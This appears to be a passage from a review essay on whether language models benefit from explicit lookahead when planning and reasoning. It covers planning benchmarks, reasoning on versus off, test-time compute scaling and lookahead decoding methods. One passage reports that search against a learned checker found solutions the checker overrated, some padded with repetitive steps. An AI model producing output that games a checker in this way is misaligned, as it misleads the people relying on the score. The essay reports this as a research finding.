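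These scores refute the claim that language models can't produce valid plans by themselves, and they make simple retrieval an unlikely explanation. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) had already reported that a better prompting method could beat earlier results obtained with an outside checker during planning. Kambhampati's argument holds up better when a plan must be guaranteed to be valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the standard problems, so a user who has to rely on a plan still needs some way to tell whether it is valid.

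The successful models reasoned in writing before they answered, so their scores don't show that better prediction replaced lookahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many more reasoning tokens when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 mainly to training for reasoning, though the two models also differ in other ways.

A valid plan doesn't always require lookahead either. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This always works and moves each block at most twice, so the model never has to compare routes. Finding a short plan is harder, because the model has to work out which blocks it can leave in place. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro's plans were often close to the shortest possible.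 The model's reasoning listed which blocks were in the way of each goal, which is better evidence than a valid plan that it considered the consequences of its moves. It did worse when the researchers restated the problem as an unfamiliar puzzle about graphs.

Success at one kind of planning may not carry over to another. *MindTopo* (2026) tests spatial properties such as enclosure and knots, and scores reasoning about a situation separately from planning in it. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 19% on reasoning and 4% on planning. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra averaged 60% and 50%, so the gap was proportionally much smaller in the stronger model.

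### The same model with reasoning on and off

Measuring how much a model gains from written reasoning requires comparing versions of it with and without that reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base but no training for long reasoning. It tests both versions on four puzzles of adjustable size with the same total number of tokens, so the version without reasoning can use its tokens for more attempts.

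On small puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better. On medium puzzles, reasoning gave a clear advantage, and on large ones both versions failed completely. The gain depended on how hard the puzzle was for the model. With the same method, reasoning made little difference on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, more on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, and the most on AIME 2025. The models may have seen some of the older questions in training, which would also make reasoning look less useful on them.

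Results across model sizes are mixed. *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference* (2025) describes models that learn from written reasoning but answer without it. Models with 32 billion parameters came within 1–2% of full reasoning on MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. On AIME 2024 and a set of olympiad problems, 4-billion-parameter models fell as much as 30–37% behind, and larger models closed much of that gap.

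This is the best evidence here that explicit lookahead helps stronger models less, because the gap also narrowed on hard problems. But the models had trained on reasoning, so the result is a case of amortisation and doesn't show that accurate next-token prediction makes reasoning unnecessary.

*StyleBench* (2025) found the opposite pattern. Prompts that tell a model to search through several lines of reasoning helped large models, mainly on harder tasks such as AIME questions and a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers, but small and medium models did no better with them than with simpler prompts. A model has to propose sensible options and judge them reasonably well before search can help, so better prediction can make lookahead more useful.

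### Extra computation or a larger model

Before reasoning models were widely available, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* whether a small model with more computation per answer could beat a model about 14 times larger. They used versions of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 competition mathematics problems, sorted into five difficulty levels by how often the small model solved them.

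The answer depends partly on how much people will use the model. Let $X$ be the computation for training the small model and $Y$ the computation for running it. A model 14 times larger needs 14 times as much of both, or $14(X+Y)$ in total. If a developer trains the small model instead and spends everything left over on its answers, each answer can use

$$\frac{14(X+Y)-X}{Y}=14+13\,\frac{X}{Y}$$

times the original computation. That is 144 times if training takes ten times as much computation as use, but only about 15 times if the proportions are reversed.

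Extra computation per answer usually beat the larger model on easy and medium problems, and sometimes on hard ones if the model would rarely be used. It helped little on the hardest problems, where the larger model was the better choice.

Most of the benefit didn't come from looking ahead. Snell and colleagues trained a checker to estimate after each step how likely a solution was to succeed. One method used the checker for best-of-$n$ sampling. Beam search used it to extend only the highest-scoring partial solutions. A third method added explicit lookahead by continuing each partial solution for up to three more steps before scoring it.

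At equal computation, the version with lookahead generally did worst. Each extra step used computation that could have gone to another attempt, and the more thorough search also found more solutions that the checker scored too highly, including some padded with repetitive steps. Because of the same checker errors, beam search lowered scores on easy problems as computation increased, though it helped on harder ones.

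*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later found that the best method also depends on the checker. A checker trained on one model's answers often scores another model's answers inaccurately. When search stops helping in an experiment, the reason may therefore be a poor checker rather than a model that no longer needs lookahead.

### Adding lookahead while a model writes

Predictive-Decoding, which Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, adds lookahead without further training or a separate checker. Before each step of a solution, the model writes several possible continuations, up to six steps long. If the model gives continuation $k$ a probability of $P_k$, a program selects it with probability

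$$\frac{e^{P_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{P_j/\tau}}$$

where a lower $\tau$ favours the most probable continuations more strongly. The program keeps only the first step of the selected continuation, and then the process starts again.

The method relies on the fact that the most probable next step may not belong to the most probable whole solution. Ma and colleagues found that on about 60% of problems from two mathematics sets, Llama-3-8B's ordinary output was noticeably less probable than another solution it could have written. On GSM8K this was true of 77% of its wrong answers and 57% of its correct ones. The association with wrong answers is therefore fairly weak, and a probable solution can still be wrong.

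Predictive-Decoding raised Llama-3-8B's score on GSM8K from 71.3% to 78.5%, but used about 21 times as much computation. Taking a majority vote among eight ordinary answers scored 80.9% with well under half of that computation. On MATH, which is harder, lookahead scored 34.0% and voting scored 31.8%. In programming, Llama's score on HumanEval rose from 44.3% to 57.3% with lookahead, but a specialised coding model got worse on another test.

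The gain was largest on the household tasks in ALFWorld. GPT-3.5's success rate rose from 6.7% to 14.9%, and the stronger Llama-3.1-70B's rose from 19.4% to 44.0%, though with about 50 times the computation. On a second set of planning tasks, the stronger model gained 3.3 points and GPT-3.5 gained 6.7. Two models and two sets of tasks are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

### The case that reasoning is greedy

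Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning can't replace lookahead. They treat it as a greedy policy, which takes whichever action scores highest now. Suppose it scores A above B. Someone can then design an environment where A leads to a dead end and B to a large reward, and the policy will choose A and miss the reward, however large it is. Beam search keeps several top options instead of one, but enough high-scoring dead ends can still crowd out the right action. Looking one step ahead solves the problem if the reward is visible from there.

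The argument is valid but depends on what the score measures. If a model has learned to score actions by their long-term results, choosing the highest score is the best policy. The two sides disagree about whether training can achieve this. The proof shows only that no fixed score works in every environment. A lookahead of fixed depth can also fail, because the environment's designer can place the reward one step beyond it. Written reasoning doesn't have to be greedy either, because a model can write out an action's consequences before choosing it, although the four-in-a-row players seemed to make little use of what they wrote.

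The experiments are more informative. Models answered questions by moving through a network of facts, such as from a film to its director to the director's birthplace. The network always contained a route to the answer. Wang and colleagues kept the model and the surrounding program the same and changed only the method for choosing each move. Their method, FLARE, uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore three moves ahead. The model evaluates the resulting routes, and the program makes one move before searching again. The table gives accuracy averaged over three sets of questions and two surrounding programs, calculated from their results.

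| Model | One step at a time | Beam search | Simple lookahead | FLARE | Gain from FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 68.5 | 71.5 | 74.2 | 79.8 | 11.3 |
| Llama 70B | 72.3 | 75.1 | 78.0 | 83.4 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4 | 74.3 | 77.9 | 83.6 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.9 | 77.9 | 80.4 | 85.9 | 12.0 |

The gain from lookahead didn't shrink in the stronger models. FLARE eliminated 36% of Llama 8B's errors and 46% of GPT-4o's. However, the models were similar in strength on this task, and none was trained in long reasoning the way OpenAI o1 was, so the table can't show how much lookahead helps current models.

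Wang and colleagues also set traps, first moves that looked good but led away from the answer. Llama 8B chose the trap 56% of the time when it picked one step at a time and 18% of the time with FLARE. When the researchers forced a correct first move, all the methods did about equally well, and when they forced the trap, all of them failed. On these questions, lookahead helped mostly by improving the first move.

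A comparison in ALFWorld weakens their broader claim. An agent that reasoned one step at a time succeeded on 61.3% of tasks, and FLARE raised this to 77.8%. A model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% with no search program, so training apparently provided nearly all of FLARE's benefit. However, the model still reasoned in writing and may have looked ahead as it did so.

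### What Tower of Hanoi failures measure

*The Illusion of Thinking* is better known for finding that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at around eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi, the disk-moving puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues later solved with 20 disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Many readers took this as proof that the models couldn't really reason.

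Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test measured willingness to write out long lists of moves. Model outputs sometimes stated that they were stopping to keep the answer short, and in a few trials models wrote a program that solved Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Lawsen also noted that another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution at the larger sizes tested. Shojaee and colleagues then limited their analysis of River Crossing to smaller sizes, but noted that length couldn't explain the Hanoi results. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of a 255-move solution.

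Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length explanation in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks.

Both sides' Hanoi results are weak evidence about lookahead because, as in the million-step experiment, a solver who knows the rule never has to compare alternatives. When Shojaee and colleagues put the full procedure in the prompt, the models failed at about the same point as before, which suggests that the difficulty was in carrying it out. In *BeyondBench* (2025), for example, a small Qwen3 model without written reasoning made 22 correct moves with seven disks, then lost track of where the disks were and put a large one on a smaller one. Writing a program that solves 15 disks shows that a model knows the rule, which it could have learned from a programming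 textbook.

River Crossing is more relevant to lookahead. Pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, and nobody may be left with someone else's partner unless their own partner is there. Gemini solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four people, but it struggled with four or five pairs when the boat held three, and used the most tokens there. The smaller boat rules out most sequences of crossings, so an early choice is more likely to lead to a dead end, and the difficulty depends more on looking ahead than on the number of moves.

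### Separating lookahead from the other uses of written reasoning

Written reasoning can help a model in at least four ways. The model can work out the consequences of possible steps (lookahead), find mistakes in earlier steps (checking), keep track of intermediate results (storage), and divide a problem into easier parts (decomposition). Turning reasoning off removes all four, so the resulting drop in performance doesn't show how much lookahead contributed.

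Storing intermediate results and breaking a problem into steps can produce large gains without lookahead. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, written reasoning greatly increased how many numbers a model could add, although the task required no planning. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) tested models on facts that change over the course of a long text. Reasoning improved accuracy by 15.4% on questions that combined several changing facts, but by 8.0% on questions that required only a count. Both kinds of question ask about what has already happened, so the larger gain probably came from tracking and combining more information. Written reasoning also lets a model do more computation in sequence, which it may need even when only one course of action is possible.

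Experiments isolate the effect of lookahead better when they change only how far ahead a system looks. Ma and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 in ALFWorld, using a fixed formula to score how close the agent was to its goal. The success rate was 7.5% when the program scored only the immediate result of each action and 13.4% when it looked six steps ahead. Extending the lookahead from one step to six raised Llama-3-8B's score from 45.1% to 57.3% on HumanEval, which tests programming, but added only 1.5 points on GSM8K, which tests simple arithmetic problems.

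Even these comparisons don't separate the effect of lookahead from that of extra computation, because looking six steps ahead on HumanEval took about six times as many tokens as looking one step ahead. Snell and colleagues held computation equal and found that lookahead did worse, but their search could exploit the checker. None of these studies ran the experiment that would better test whether lookahead helps stronger models less. It would give reasoning models of several sizes the same number of tokens and a reliable checker, and vary only how many steps ahead they could explore. The problems would have to be hard enough that even the strongest model made mistakes.
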